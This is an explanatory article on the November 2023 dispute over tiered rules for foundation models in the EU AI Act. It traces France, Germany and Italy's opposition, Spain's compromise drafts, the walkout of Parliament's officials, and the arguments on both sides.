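# France's opposition to tiered rules for foundation models in the EU AI Act, November 2023

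## The tiered proposal and the meeting of 10 November 2023

The AI Act is the European Union's regulation on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021, negotiators reached a political deal in December 2023, and it entered into force in August 2024. A month before the deal, the talks nearly failed over foundation models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, which are trained on broad data and which developers can adapt to many tasks. (The final law uses the term "general-purpose AI model".) Spain, then chairing the Council, where member states' governments negotiate and vote, had proposed a tiered approach with light legal duties for all foundation models and heavier ones for the most powerful. France opposed the proposal, and Germany and Italy joined France. On 10 November 2023, officials from the European Parliament walked out of a meeting with the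 Council's side, which no longer had a position to offer them.

### A law built around uses

The Commission had designed the Act around how people use AI. According to Kutterer's *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (2024), the 2021 proposal banned a few uses outright, set strict requirements for high-risk ones (software that sorts job applications is a standard example) and required only transparency in certain low-risk cases. The Commission estimated that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. Most duties fell on the provider of the finished system, much as product-safety law holds the manufacturer responsible. A firm that supplied a pre-trained model to that provider only had to cooperate with it. According to Kutterer, the Commission divided duties this way because it had narrow models in mind, each trained for one job such as classifying images.

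A foundation model does not fit this scheme well. Its developer cannot say in advance what customers will use it for, and the customers know little about how the developer trained and tested it.

The Council had changed its approach to general-purpose AI more than once before 2023. *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* (Kohn and van Neerven, 2023) reports that Slovenia, which chaired the Council in late 2021, kept such AI out of the Act unless someone sold or used it for an application the Act covered. France, which later led the opposition in November 2023, took over the chair in January 2022 and widened the draft. It added a title for general-purpose AI systems, meaning products such as ChatGPT that a company builds on a foundation model, and extended some of the high-risk duties to systems that might serve high-risk uses. The title did not cover the foundation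 models themselves. The Czech presidency completed the Council's position in December 2022 and left the details to a later act of the Commission, which Kutterer reads as a way of avoiding a clash between governments whose views were diverging. Providers could also avoid the duties by forbidding high-risk uses in their terms.

OpenAI had released ChatGPT a few days earlier, and by January it had over 100 million users. Parliament was behind the Council with its own position, and the delay gave it time to take the new models into account. The text it adopted on 14 June 2023 contained an Article 28b with duties for every foundation model, whatever its use. Inside Privacy (2023), a blog of the law firm Covington, went through the article when Parliament's committees agreed it in May. It defined a foundation model as one "trained on broad data at scale", designed for general output and adaptable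 to many distinct tasks. The provider had to:

- show, through design, testing and analysis, that it had identified and reduced foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law;
- examine its data sources for suitability and bias;
- reach appropriate levels of performance, predictability, safety and cybersecurity, and meet sustainability standards;
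- write documentation and instructions for the companies building on the model;
- register the model in an EU database.

Providers of models for generative AI also had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data. None of these requirements had a size threshold.

The Council and Parliament therefore entered negotiations with rules for different things. The presidency explained the difference to the governments in a note of 28 November, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). The Council's Article 4b covered general-purpose systems that might become part of high-risk ones, and let the Commission adjust the requirements later. Parliament's Article 28b covered the model before anyone had built it into a system, and set the requirements in the law itself.

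### The October paper

EU institutions settle such differences in trilogues, closed negotiations between Parliament, the Council and the Commission. Negotiators take the decisions in political trilogues, and officials prepare the text in technical meetings between them. The member state holding the Council presidency speaks for all 27 governments and has to go back to them when it wants to depart from their agreed position.

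The idea of tiers seems to have come from the Commission. Open Future's *Commission proposes a "two tier compromise solution" for foundation models* (2023) relays a report by the news outlet Contexte that the Commission suggested the compromise verbally at the political trilogue of 2 and 3 October. All foundation models would follow good practice in areas such as documentation and testing, and those with significant impact would also face evaluations or outside audits. One unnamed source told Contexte that the threshold was "not yet clear", and another thought size could be a criterion.

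Two weeks later, on 17 October, Spain set out a fuller version, now with three groups, in a Council of the European Union note titled *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). The November note has the same title.

| Group | What brings a provider into it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| All foundation models | The model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks | Document the model, its training and internal red-teaming; evaluate it on standard benchmarks; inform downstream companies and let them test it |
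| "Very capable" foundation models | Training compute above a threshold | The duties for all foundation models, plus external red-teaming, a system for assessing and reducing risks, and compliance checks by independent auditors |
| General-purpose AI systems used at scale | [10 000] registered business users or [45 million] registered end users | External red-teaming; a system for assessing and reducing risks |

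Red-teaming means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. A new AI Office inside the Commission would vet the outside testers, receive their results and enforce the rules, and could suspend a model as a last resort. The presidency justified the heavier duties by citing "systemic risk". Its examples were a risk to life or public health at large and harm to democratic processes through mass disinformation.

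Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The presidency chose it because nobody had tools to predict or measure what the most advanced models could do, and compute was the proxy researchers had found. The presidency acknowledged that the research was very recent, covered only large language models, and would become outdated as models became more efficient. Exceeding the compute threshold would therefore create only a presumption that a model was very capable. The provider would have to notify the AI Office but could argue against the presumption. In exceptional cases, the Office could treat a model below the threshold as very capable, for instance after a warning from scientists. The presidency also suggested measuring the amount of training data and the number of high-risk applications that companies had built on the model.

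The paper gives no compute figure for the threshold, which was to correspond to the best models "expected to be released in 2024/25". The only numbers are the two for users, and the presidency put both in square brackets, which in EU drafts usually means that a point is still open.

The European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), a statement of 24 October signed with three companies, including the German model developer Aleph Alpha, accepted tiers in principle but rejected defining them by compute. The signatories argued that compute had no bearing on a model's risk, that any fixed threshold would need constant updating, and that developers could easily get around it. They wanted to sort models by openness instead. Developers that published their model, documentation of its risks and a guide to responsible use would have no further obligations,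 while closed models would face external red-teaming and audits. This is a lobbying document and the proposal suited its signatories, but it called for binding duties on at least some models, which several governments would not accept on 10 November.

### An agreement without a mandate

The political trilogue of 24 October went well by most accounts. Agence Europe's *Despite progress on foundation models, negotiations between EU Council and European Parliament* reported progress on foundation models. The next political round was set for 6 December. Kohn and van Neerven write that an agreement on tiers appeared likely, and that Parliament had given up its plan for uniform rules to reach it. Morgan Lewis' *European Trilogue Session on EU AI Act Concludes with Questions Remaining* (2023) noted that the criteria for the upper tier were still missing. Parliament's side also disliked the idea of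 funding the AI Office with a fee on providers.

The consensus of 24 October was between negotiators, and the governments had not yet approved it. Their formal position was still that of December 2022, which placed no duties on models as such. In the Council paper of 17 October, the presidency had listed foundation models among the topics for political guidance, separately from those ready for a provisional deal. It described its tiers as a "landing zone", without legal drafting, and asked the governments for early feedback. Officials would write the legal text after 24 October, and only then would Spain ask the governments for a revised mandate, in time for 6 December. The presidency told the governments that it had consulted their officials between 4 and 12 October and had addressed all the concerns they raised. Either some governments had not raised their concerns or they formed them later.

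### The drafts of 5 and 8 November

Spain circulated its first legal draft on Sunday 5 November, and Euractiv, a Brussels news outlet, reported on it two days later. The draft now called the upper tier "high-impact" foundation models. According to Kohn and van Neerven's summary, all providers of foundation models would have to document their models' performance and limits and prove that they complied with copyright law. Providers of the most powerful models would also have to register them in the EU's public database, assess their systemic risks and undergo audits. The summary mentions no tier based on user numbers. Providers of general-purpose systems that licensed a system to a company that wanted it for high-risk purposes would have to state the possible high-risk uses and supply the information the company needed to comply.

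The proposed enforcement rules were stricter than anything in the Council's earlier position. Akin's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023) dates the governance proposal to 7 November. Under the proposal, only the Commission would investigate and enforce the obligations on foundation models, either on its own initiative or after a complaint. It could demand access to a model, have red teams test high-impact models, order a provider to comply and impose sanctions. Digital Watch's *EU Council's Spanish presidency proposes governance framework for AI foundation models* adds that the Commission could delegate audits to independent auditors or vetted red-teamers, and that a scientific panel would advise on high-impact models. It also reports that the draft left the size of the penalties open.

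On Wednesday 8 November, the offices of Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, the co-rapporteurs who led Parliament's work on the Act, sent other members their reaction to the proposal. Parliament and Spain disagreed over who should define "high-impact". Spain wanted the Commission to set the criteria in secondary legislation within 18 months of the Act's entry into force. Parliament thought the decision too important to leave to the Commission and wanted the criteria in the Act itself. The co-rapporteurs proposed four, which DLA Piper's *EU AI Act update* (2023) lists as the size of the data sample, the number of model parameters, the computing resources and the results on performance benchmarks. Under their proposal, the Commission would then develop a method for assessing the thresholds and adjust them as the technology changed.

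Neither side seems to have proposed a numerical threshold before the talks broke down. The October paper gives no compute figure, and published accounts of the November drafts mention only criteria and a method to be set out later. On 9 November, a government therefore could not have determined whether a domestic company would fall in the upper tier. The Council note of 28 November set the compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and the negotiators settled on 10²⁵ in the December deal.

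### Thursday and Friday

On Thursday 9 November the draft went before the Telecom Working Party, the Council body in which officials from the member states prepare its position on the Act. Euractiv reported the next day, in *EU's AI Act negotiations hit the brakes over foundation models*, that several delegations, above all those of France, Germany and Italy, had spoken against any regulation of foundation models. Thomas Mangin's *AI Act', co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models*, written for the news agency Agence Europe, described a milder position, in which several states including France and Germany opposed the tiered approach and wanted the law to look at the risk of AI systems rather than of models. The two positions differ because a government could reject tiers and still accept some light duty on every model. The paper that the three governments wrote later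 in the month was closer to the position Mangin described.

Accounts also differ on who took part. Mangin and *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, both name two member states, France and Germany. On 19 November, Euractiv (2023) described an opposition that began with France and then gained the support of Germany and Italy. France's lead is reasonably well attested, but the evidence for Italy's part on the 9th comes mostly from Euractiv.

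At the meeting with Parliament on Friday 10 November, the Spanish presidency asked Parliament's side to rethink the tiers, and about ninety minutes of questions followed, according to Euractiv's report that day. The objection was that the tiers amounted to a "regulation in the regulation", a second scheme inside the Act that would harm innovation and undercut the Act's focus on the risk of each use. The Commission's representatives stayed silent, although the Commission had suggested the tiers five weeks before. Parliament's officials ended the meeting two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss.

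The walkout is well supported. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023), a German report of 13 November, also says that Parliament's representatives left the room together, and that they did so because the presidency had no clear negotiating mandate. Kai Zenner, adviser to the German member Axel Voss, told IAPP the following Wednesday that "as we in Parliament left the room" he would have given the Act a chance of 0% or perhaps 10%. The ninety minutes, the Commission's silence and the wording of Spain's request are less certain, because they rest on officials whom Euractiv did not name, and each side has reasons to describe a walkout in its own way.

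The meeting of 10 November was a technical one. Ministers and leading members of Parliament did not meet to decide anything that day, and the next political trilogue remained fixed for 6 December. Some later accounts make this unclear. Bareis (2023), in *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act*, places the deadlock "in the trilogue", and Table.Media's "technical trilogue" is accurate but easy to misread. Kohn and van Neerven confuse the meeting with the Council working party's meeting of 9 November, which they say Parliament's representatives cut short. That cannot be right, because Parliament has no seat in the working party. Talks continued after 10 November, and Mangin lists a technical meeting for the following Tuesday and six more before 6 December.

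### Why three governments were enough

France, Germany and Italy could not formally block the AI Act on their own. The Council adopts such laws by qualified majority. According to the Council of the European Union's *Qualified majority* page, at least 55% of the member states (15 of 27) must vote in favour, and they must represent at least 65% of the EU's population. France, Germany and Italy have close to half of that population between them, so the other 24 states fall well short of 65%. But a blocking minority needs at least four states. If only three vote against, the population condition no longer applies and the law passes.

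The three therefore needed the support of only one more government, from a country of any size. An abstention would have been enough, because it counts as a vote against. Euractiv and Agence Europe both wrote that "several" states objected, which suggests that a fourth was within reach, though neither report identifies it. By 21 November, a second Table.Media report said it was foreseeable that statutory rules for foundation models would not win a qualified majority in the Council.

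Nobody voted on 9 November, but Spain could already see that it might have to take back in December anything it promised Parliament on 10 November, because it still needed the governments' approval for the revised mandate. It also had little time left. Belgium would take over the presidency in January, and DLA Piper estimated that it would have only a few weeks to finish the file before Parliament dissolved for the June 2024 elections.

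## France's case: regulate uses and leave models to codes of conduct

The French government made most of its public statements about foundation models before or after the week in which the talks broke down. The statement closest to the breakdown was a video message that President Emmanuel Macron sent to a start-up event on 17 November. The fullest statement was a joint paper with Germany and Italy, which reached the press that weekend. Bruno Le Maire, minister for the economy, finance and digital sovereignty, and Jean-Noël Barrot, the digital minister, made their main remarks in the months before and after.

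These statements contain three independent arguments: that the risks of AI arise in its use, that rules on models burden young European firms the most, and that Europe needs its own models to avoid depending on American and Chinese ones.

### Risk arises in use

Macron made the first argument in a message on 17 November, saying that the law should "regulate the uses, rather than the technologies themselves" and that regulation had to be "controlled, not punitive", according to an AFP report in Manila Bulletin, *France's Macron warns against 'punitive' AI regulation* (2023). The message was for the launch of Kyutai, a nonprofit laboratory with almost €300 million in funding and plans to develop new models, so Macron was addressing people whom rules on models would have affected.

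By France's reasoning, a model harms nobody until someone uses it in a product. One company may use it to summarise minutes and another to rank job applicants, and only the second use threatens anyone's rights. The company ranking applicants knows how it is using the model, and the Act already gave the provider of such a system strict duties. A duty on the model itself would also cover the harmless uses, and it would fall on a developer who cannot foresee every use.

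France could also point out that the law had begun as a set of rules for uses of AI. On this view, Parliament and Spain, not France, were departing from the original plan.

Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the Paris start-up Mistral AI, gave the developers' version of this argument, which Willison (2023) quoted on a programming blog on 16 November. Mensch described a foundation model as the engine behind some applications and compared it with the programming language C. He argued that although people write malware in C, governments respond by banning malware and strengthening networks, not by regulating the language. He considered foundation models a more abstract way to program a computer than C, and said that "nothing in their behaviour justifies a change in the regulatory framework".

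The comparison depends mostly on that last clause. It works if a model is as inert as a programming language, and it weakens the more a model supplies abilities its user lacks. Only evidence about models can settle which is closer to the truth. The analogy also goes further than the French government did, since the joint paper would have required developers to publish a safety document for every foundation model, which nobody has to do for C.

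### The cost to young firms

Macron had made the economic case in June 2023 at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris. He spoke about AI for 16 minutes there in reply to a question from Mensch, according to French Tech Journal's *In The Spotlight* (2023). The law firm Kramer Levin quotes him as wanting to take part in regulation "but with the broadest possible scope", because a tighter scope made innovation more rigid. He said the worst case would be a Europe that invested much less than the United States and China, produced no leading companies and decided "to start with regulation".

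At about the same time, Barrot told Politico that Parliament's position was "excessive" and might stop European companies from developing systems like ChatGPT. AI Business' *France*, which reports the interview, is undated but describes Parliament's vote of 14 June as still to come. Barrot was therefore objecting to Parliament's original text, which imposed duties on every foundation model regardless of size, and not to the tiers, which Spain proposed four months later. In the same interview he complained that the Act did not cover intellectual property, disinformation and privacy, so he was not asking for less law across the board.

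The ministers did not estimate the cost and mostly did not explain how it would do harm. Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the industry association DigitalEurope, was more specific after the December deal. She said companies would need large resources to comply with this and other new EU laws, and would spend money on lawyers that could have gone to data engineers, according to a Slovenian report, Računalniške novice's *Emmanuel Macron warns that the new act on artificial intelligence may hinder* (2023). A start-up has fewer engineers to spare than Google, which is presumably why the French government worried about Mistral in particular.

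Macron returned to the subject in Toulouse on 11 December, three days after the negotiators reached their deal. According to the same Slovenian report, he cited Mistral, then eight months old and valued by its investors at €2 billion, as an example of French genius. He said France was probably the leading AI country in continental Europe and close behind Britain, which would not have these rules on foundation models. Brussels Signal's *EU's AI regulation framework 'not a good idea', Macron says* also reports his warning that Europe would have to revisit the rules if they caused it to lose "leaders or pioneers". The headline is broader than the remark. In the longer quotation, Macron says it is a bad idea to regulate faster and harder than one's competitors and so end up with rules for things Europe no longer makes.

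The comparison with Britain is weaker than it seems. Constance Le Grip, a deputy from Macron's party, told a National Assembly committee on 15 November that companies operating in the EU would have to follow the Act whatever their nationality (Le Grip, 2023, *L'harmonisation des règles concernant l'intelligence artificielle*). A British developer selling in France would have the same duties as Mistral and could avoid them only by staying out of the EU market. But it could grow at home first and comply later, and that head start might matter for a young firm.

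France opposed the tiers even though they seem to address any concern about small companies, since the heavy duties would fall only on the most powerful models. One possible reason is that lawmakers had not yet set a number for the threshold, so it was unclear whether Mistral's models would be above it.

### Dependence on American and Chinese models

Le Maire's best-known line, that Europe should innovate before it regulates, is part of the third argument. On 5 October 2023, five weeks before the breakdown, he told a conference of the public investment bank Bpifrance that France and Europe had to create their own generative AI. Bloomberg Law's *France's Le Maire Calls for Increased Tech Innovation Investment* (2023) reports him saying that Europeans should think first about innovating and investing instead of "systematically thinking about regulating", and should not let American or Chinese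 technology overtake them "a second time". He did not mention foundation-model rules in the quoted remarks, and Spain did not circulate its paper on tiers until twelve days later.

Barrot told Politico in an interview that Parliament's position came just when Europe had a "pressing obligation" to develop generative models within months, so that it would not have to rely on foreign ones "in the years and decades to come". Tech Monitor quoted the same words after the June vote.

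A stronger argument than the fear of falling behind is that the rules of a Europe without developers might have little effect, because its companies and public services would need foreign systems too badly to refuse them. Alexandre Sabatou, a deputy of the far-right opposition party Rassemblement National, told the committee on 15 November that if Europe fell too far behind, it might have to use American and Chinese systems that performed better and did not respect its rules, and would then lose on both counts. Macron made nearly the same point in Toulouse when he spoke of regulating things "that we no longer produce or invent".

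All this gives Europe a reason to want its own models, but it does not show that duties to document and test them would prevent anyone from building them. Le Maire's account of what held Europe back emphasised finance instead. European Newsroom, a joint service of European news agencies, reported that at a meeting in Rome on 30 October he compared a year's investment in AI in the United States (€50 billion), China (€10 billion) and the EU (€5 billion). On 15 February 2024, with the text of the Act already settled, he spoke at the opening of Google's AI centre in Paris. In that speech, *Discours de Bruno Le Maire à l'occasion de l'ouverture du Hub* (Le Maire, 2024), he repeated that "we must innovate before regulating" (in French) and added that people who begin by regulating an innovation have generally not mastered it. But the weakness he described in Europe was a lack of finance: AI needed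 tens of billions of euros, which banks could not supply but a European capital market might. He also thanked Google's chief executive for helping France to lead, so his idea of independence evidently included a role for American companies.

Macron kept to the theme after the Act became law. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, he promised "We will simplify" and said he wanted Europe to "resynchronise with the rest of the world", according to Silicon UK's *France, EU Promise Simplified Regulation For AI Growth*. His emphasis had shifted somewhat by 19 February 2026, when he said in New Delhi that he was determined "to continue to shape the rules of the game", as Free Malaysia Today's *Macron tells AI summit he's determined to 'shape rules' with allies* (2026) reports.

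### Why Germany and Italy joined

In Rome, Le Maire met Robert Habeck, the German economy minister, Adolfo Urso, the Italian minister for enterprises, and industry representatives. The meeting was the second in a series that had begun in Berlin with critical raw materials. The joint statement, available on the Italian Embassy in Paris's page *Italia, Germania e Francia rafforzano la cooperazione sull'intelligenza artificiale*, welcomes the progress of the AI Act and commits the ministers to "reducing unnecessary administrative burdens on Companies that would hinder Europe's ability to innovate". The joint paper of November repeats that wording.

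The three governments shared a position, and some of its wording, ten days before their officials spoke against the tiers in Brussels. The Rome statement does not mention tiers or object to duties on models, so it is not evidence that they had already agreed to oppose the tiers. In his contribution to the statement, Le Maire looked forward to the Act as the means of reducing the risks.

Habeck, the German minister, came closest to the later position. He wanted innovation-friendly rules, "including general purpose AI", that applied "where specific risks arise in application". He also warned in Rome that Europe might end up "regulating a market that no longer exists". European Newsroom reported this as a complaint about how slowly Europe took decisions, though it sounds like what Macron said in Toulouse.

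Two other members of the German government gave their reasons after the joint paper came out, as Euronews (2023) reported on 19 November. Volker Wissing, the digital minister, said that Germany had to regulate applications and leave the technology alone "if we want to play in the top AI league worldwide". Franziska Brantner, state secretary in Habeck's ministry, more cautiously spoke of balancing opportunities against risks in a field that nobody had yet defined, legally or technically. Wissing's remark combines two of the French arguments, that regulating uses is the right principle and that it helps a country stay competitive.

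Italy's reasons for opposing duties on models are harder to find. In Rome, Urso spoke of a "shared vision", working "hand-in-hand with industry", new national provisions and Italy's coming presidency of the G7, the group of seven large advanced economies, but none of this explains the objection.

Verfassungsblog (2023), a German blog on constitutional law, wrote on 5 December that the three governments had acted under pressure from Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha. This explanation does not fully match Aleph Alpha's public position. The company had signed the European AI Forum's statement of 24 October, which accepted outside testing and audits for closed models, while the joint paper asked for neither.

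### What the joint paper proposed

Italy, France and Germany's *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* is a non-paper, an informal position document without official status, and runs to about two pages. Reuters' *Exclusive-Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* (2023) broke the news of it over the weekend of 18 and 19 November, and Table.Media had a copy by Monday 20 November. The three governments begin by welcoming the Act and Spain's search for a compromise, ask for clear definitions, and then set out their position.

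| Subject | What the three governments wanted |
|---|---|
| General-purpose AI systems | Regulation in the Act, with help from European technical standards |
| Tiers for foundation models | None |
| Rules for foundation models | No "un-tested norms"; codes of conduct "in the meantime", possibly following the G7's principles |
| Model cards | Every developer must write one for each foundation model and make it available |
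| Governance body | It could help to write guidelines and check the model cards |
| Breaches | Companies can report a developer; the authority should publish suspected violations |
| Sanctions | None at first; possible later |

The first row shows the concession Italy, France and Germany made, which was to accept binding law for general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT, but not for models such as GPT-4. Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models* likewise interpreted the paper as a request to shift what the law regulates from models to systems. This was close to the Council's December 2022 position, with model cards added. It would have favoured companies that released only a model and left the products to their customers. They would have had to provide model cards, while a company that sold a chatbot would have come under the Act.

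"Mandatory self-regulation" sounds like a contradiction, and early reports differed over its meaning. Rinke (2023), in *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation*, an early version of the Reuters story, described binding voluntary commitments for large and small providers. The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* took this to mean rules that would bind a company once it had signed up. The paper itself is clearer about model cards. It calls producing one "for each foundation model" "the mandatory element of this self-regulation", and that sentence does not limit the requirement to companies that sign up.

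Under this form of self-regulation, the model card would have to explain how the model worked, what it could do and what its limits were, but developers' own best practice would determine the detail. The governments gave examples of what companies already published: the number of parameters, the intended use, the results of studies on bias, and red-teaming for security. They did not propose requiring developers to let outsiders test their models, whereas Spain's draft required this for the most powerful ones.

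Sanctions were a distant prospect. Before any could apply:

- an observation period of a fixed length had to pass;
- developers had to breach the transparency requirements of the codes repeatedly;
- someone had to observe and report the breaches, and the developers had to leave them uncorrected;
- an analysis and an impact assessment had to examine the failures and how best to address them.

Even then, sanctions were only a possibility, since the wording was that a sanction system "could" follow. Until that point, a developer risked only bad publicity, though this was a real risk because the authority was to publish even suspected violations. The larger gap was that the sanctions clause covered only transparency, so a developer could comply with it by publishing an honest model card for a dangerous model.

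The best argument for the scheme is that it would apply "in the meantime". Nobody in 2023 had much experience of regulating these models, and even the Spanish presidency had acknowledged weaknesses in its compute threshold. A government could reasonably want to see how developers behaved under a light duty, and which failures occurred, before writing a stricter law. The codes could also build on the voluntary code of conduct for AI developers that the G7 countries had agreed on 30 October, the day of the Rome meeting.

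The paper gives no reason for rejecting the tiers beyond its general preference for regulating applications. The Decoder's report adds that rules binding only the large providers, most of them American, might make customers trust the smaller European ones less. This is a reasonable commercial argument, but it conflicts with the argument about costs. If young firms benefit from having the same obligations as OpenAI, those obligations are not purely a burden. The two arguments are compatible only if the shared obligations are very light, and providing a model card was a light obligation.

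### The National Assembly's committee

On 15 November, three days before the news of the joint paper, the Assembly's committee on European affairs debated the Act and adopted an opinion addressed to the Commission and the European Parliament. Le Grip, who drafted it, partly followed the government's line. In the published text of the presentation, Le Grip argued that rules for foundation models should rest on proven risks ("risques avérés") and that excessive constraints, by intervening too far up the value chain, might stop a European industry from emerging. The official minutes, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu no 50* (2023), record a milder version, in which the largest models should be regulated without preventing such an industry from taking shape.

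Le Grip's position differed from the joint paper on two other points. Le Grip wanted different obligations for the technology giants and smaller companies, a distinction the three governments were about to reject for foundation models. Le Grip also told the committee that self-regulation could not have provided the legal certainty the single market needed. That remark concerned the Act as a whole, so it does not directly contradict the paper, but it is in tension with the proposal for codes of conduct.

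The debate moved the text slightly away from deregulation. Manuel Bompard of the left-wing La France Insoumise objected to a passage calling for a "flexible framework" for European companies and warned against substandard regulation. The committee replaced the phrase with a call to support those companies while respecting the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

Le Grip's *Avis politique sur le règlement établissant des règles harmonisées concernant l'intelligence artificielle* (2023), the opinion the committee adopted, does not mention foundation models. Le Grip's presentation listed the design of the AI Office and security services' use of AI among the matters still open, but did not mention that talks on foundation models had broken down five days earlier. The opinion endorses criteria that take account of company size, calls for an early review of the law, supports the progress made in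 the trilogues and expresses hope for an overall agreement by the end of 2023.

On 5 December, the day before the last scheduled trilogue, Barrot told reporters that the two sides were moving closer but still had to work on general-purpose AI and biometric surveillance. Barrot said there were too many points to settle in one night and added, "If we have a further trilogue it is fine". The remarks appear in The Fox Posts' *More talks required on AI rules French minister says*, a blog's copy of a news report.

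## Parliament's case: binding duties for the most powerful models

Parliament's co-rapporteurs, Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei, responded on 15 November, five days after the walkout, at a conference of privacy professionals in Brussels. According to IAPP, Tudorache called foundation models the "most difficult" of three open issues. The others were police use of facial recognition and similar technology in public places, and the division of enforcement between national authorities and the EU. He spoke of "strong forces at play", which he did not name in the remarks IAPP reported, and said Parliament wanted neither to under-regulate nor to over-regulate the models. He thought the negotiators had to solve the three issues together, so a stalemate over models could hold up the whole law. Parliament had set aside all of 6 December, and the night if necessary, which he regarded "as the last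 date".

Benifei said Parliament felt "the urge to come to an agreement" because others were already acting, citing the American executive order on AI, the British safety summit and the G7 code of conduct. He feared that Europe would regulate after its rivals, whereas Macron feared that it would regulate before them. But the summit and the G7 code imposed no legal duties, so Europe was not yet behind on binding rules. Benifei was also willing to leave some details to the future AI Office. "We can decide not to decide on every aspect", he said, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European Parliament will not compromise on fundamental rights*.

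In an interview on 15 November, the adviser Kai Zenner put the Act's chances at about even. He recalled seeing almost no chance for it when he left the room on 10 November.

The harshest reaction to the joint paper of France, Germany and Italy was anonymous. When the paper leaked that weekend, a parliament official told Euractiv, "This is a declaration of war". Silicon UK attributes the phrase to an unnamed member of Parliament's negotiating team speaking to Politico. A third version, from the campaign group ControlAI, adds that the plan was like a climate law that left out oil companies (Davies, 2023, *The new EU AI Act is under threat from lobbyists*, Euronews). All three versions may come from the same person. Table.Media confirms that the paper met with rejection in Parliament, but neither co-rapporteur used such language in the statements reported under their names.

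### What Parliament had already given up

In an open letter of April 2023, Members of the European Parliament (2023) said they were "determined to provide" rules "specifically tailored to foundation models" within the AI Act. Parliament's position, adopted in June, included such rules in Article 28b, which applied to foundation models of any size.

Parliament accepted tiers in October, giving up its demand that risks be assessed and reduced for all foundation models, not only the most powerful. Some of Parliament's allies thought this an improvement. Open Future's *The EU should not trust AI companies to self-regulate* (2023) argued that independent open-source developers could not have met the June requirements. In July, Open Future had joined GitHub, Hugging Face and others in proposing basic duties for all models and heavier ones for models that well-resourced companies deployed at scale.

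The joint paper then asked Parliament to give up the upper tier as well. Parliament had moved towards the Council's position on the understanding that the largest developers would still have legal duties. Without those duties, it would have gained almost nothing in return. The co-rapporteurs also needed the full Parliament to approve any deal. They could negotiate the criteria for the upper tier and the list of duties, but they would not accept a text with no binding duties.

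### Flaws that arise in training

France held that risk arises in use. Parliament's supporters accepted that much of it does, but argued that some of the causes may be impossible to remove by then. A developer chooses the training data, trains the model and adds safeguards. Another company then buys access and builds, for example, a tool for ranking job applicants. If the model has learned a bias against older applicants, the second company can test its own tool and filter some of the results, but it usually cannot inspect the data or retrain the model.

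Gary Marcus's *Give me compromise, or give me chaos* quoted at length from two open letters that made this case. Marcus, an AI researcher, had signed both, as had the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. The letter to the German government said that only the developers knew a model's training data, the design of its safeguards and its likely weaknesses, so if they did not reduce severe risks, nobody would. The second letter called a foundation model a possible "single point of failure for thousands of downstream applications". One flaw could therefore appear in many products at once, and each company using the model would have to discover it separately.

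The Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* (2023) disputed the idea that a general-purpose AI model is a neutral tool. Critics of regulation had compared such models to a hammer, much as Arthur Mensch of Mistral compared them to a programming language. The institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, replied that few other products can give people instructions for making malware, weapons or pathogens. It added that companies such as OpenAI already treat their models as products by charging for access. The first argument is weaker because the institute cited no tests of how much help the models of 2023 gave.

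The argument from training does not settle how much the law should demand of developers. Bengio, Chatila, Miailhe and eleven other specialists wrote in *Le Monde* on 27 November that even the designers of these models do not understand precisely how they work (*Renoncer à un encadrement juridique ambitieux de l'intelligence artificielle affaiblirait la position*, 2023). That is a reason to test a model before selling it, but it also means that a developer might meet every legal requirement and still miss a serious flaw.

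Researchers were also divided. The Innovator reported that Yann LeCun disagreed on the issue with Bengio and Hinton, with whom he had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize. LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta, which develops such models.

### The cost to companies downstream

The French government's concern was what rules would cost Mistral, but Parliament's supporters worried about the much larger number of companies that would only use someone else's model. The Act would hold those companies responsible for their high-risk products in any case. If developers had no duties, the companies would have to prove the safety of models they had not built and could not examine, and the second open letter warned that they would become "liability magnets". The letter estimated that the upper tier would cover fewer than 20 developers worldwide, each capitalised at more than $100 million,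 compared with thousands of European companies deploying their models.

These figures did not guarantee that Mistral would avoid the binding duties. Its valuation was far above $100 million by December, and it could have entered the upper tier by training a large enough model.

Bengio and colleagues wrote their article in *Le Monde* for readers who cared about French industry. They argued that French strength in aircraft, cars and energy rested on making critical systems reliable, and that unreliable models from suppliers without responsibilities would endanger that strength. They also predicted, without evidence, that compliance with the Act would serve European developers as a label of trust.

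The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a small-business association, supported Parliament only in part. In *Tiered based regulation of AI foundation models to support SME innovation*, published just before the final trilogue, it welcomed deregulation for start-ups and medium-sized companies that develop models. It wanted outside assessment of very large models, because their providers would otherwise push the work of compliance onto customers. It suggested identifying these models by computing power, end users and business users. Its president, Oliver Grün, said that the law should essentially regulate applications, and models only "if they dominate the market". His emphasis on applications matched the French government's position. According to DW, the alliance claims to represent more than 45,000 enterprises, so its support mattered in a dispute about who spoke for European business.

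The Mozilla Foundation, which promotes an open internet, supported tiers but wanted small companies and research non-profits to be able to apply for waivers if they released advanced open-source models.

Few participants tried to estimate the cost of the duties. Stanford CRFM, the university's research centre on foundation models, did so on 1 December in a proposal meant as common ground between the negotiators. It suggested registration for all models and a public transparency report with 16 items, from the amount of computing used to the model's known limits. It judged the extra cost "minimal" for 13 items because developers already had the information. It expected "some cost" for the other three: the sources of the training data, a summary of that data, and the model's risks together with the steps taken to reduce them.

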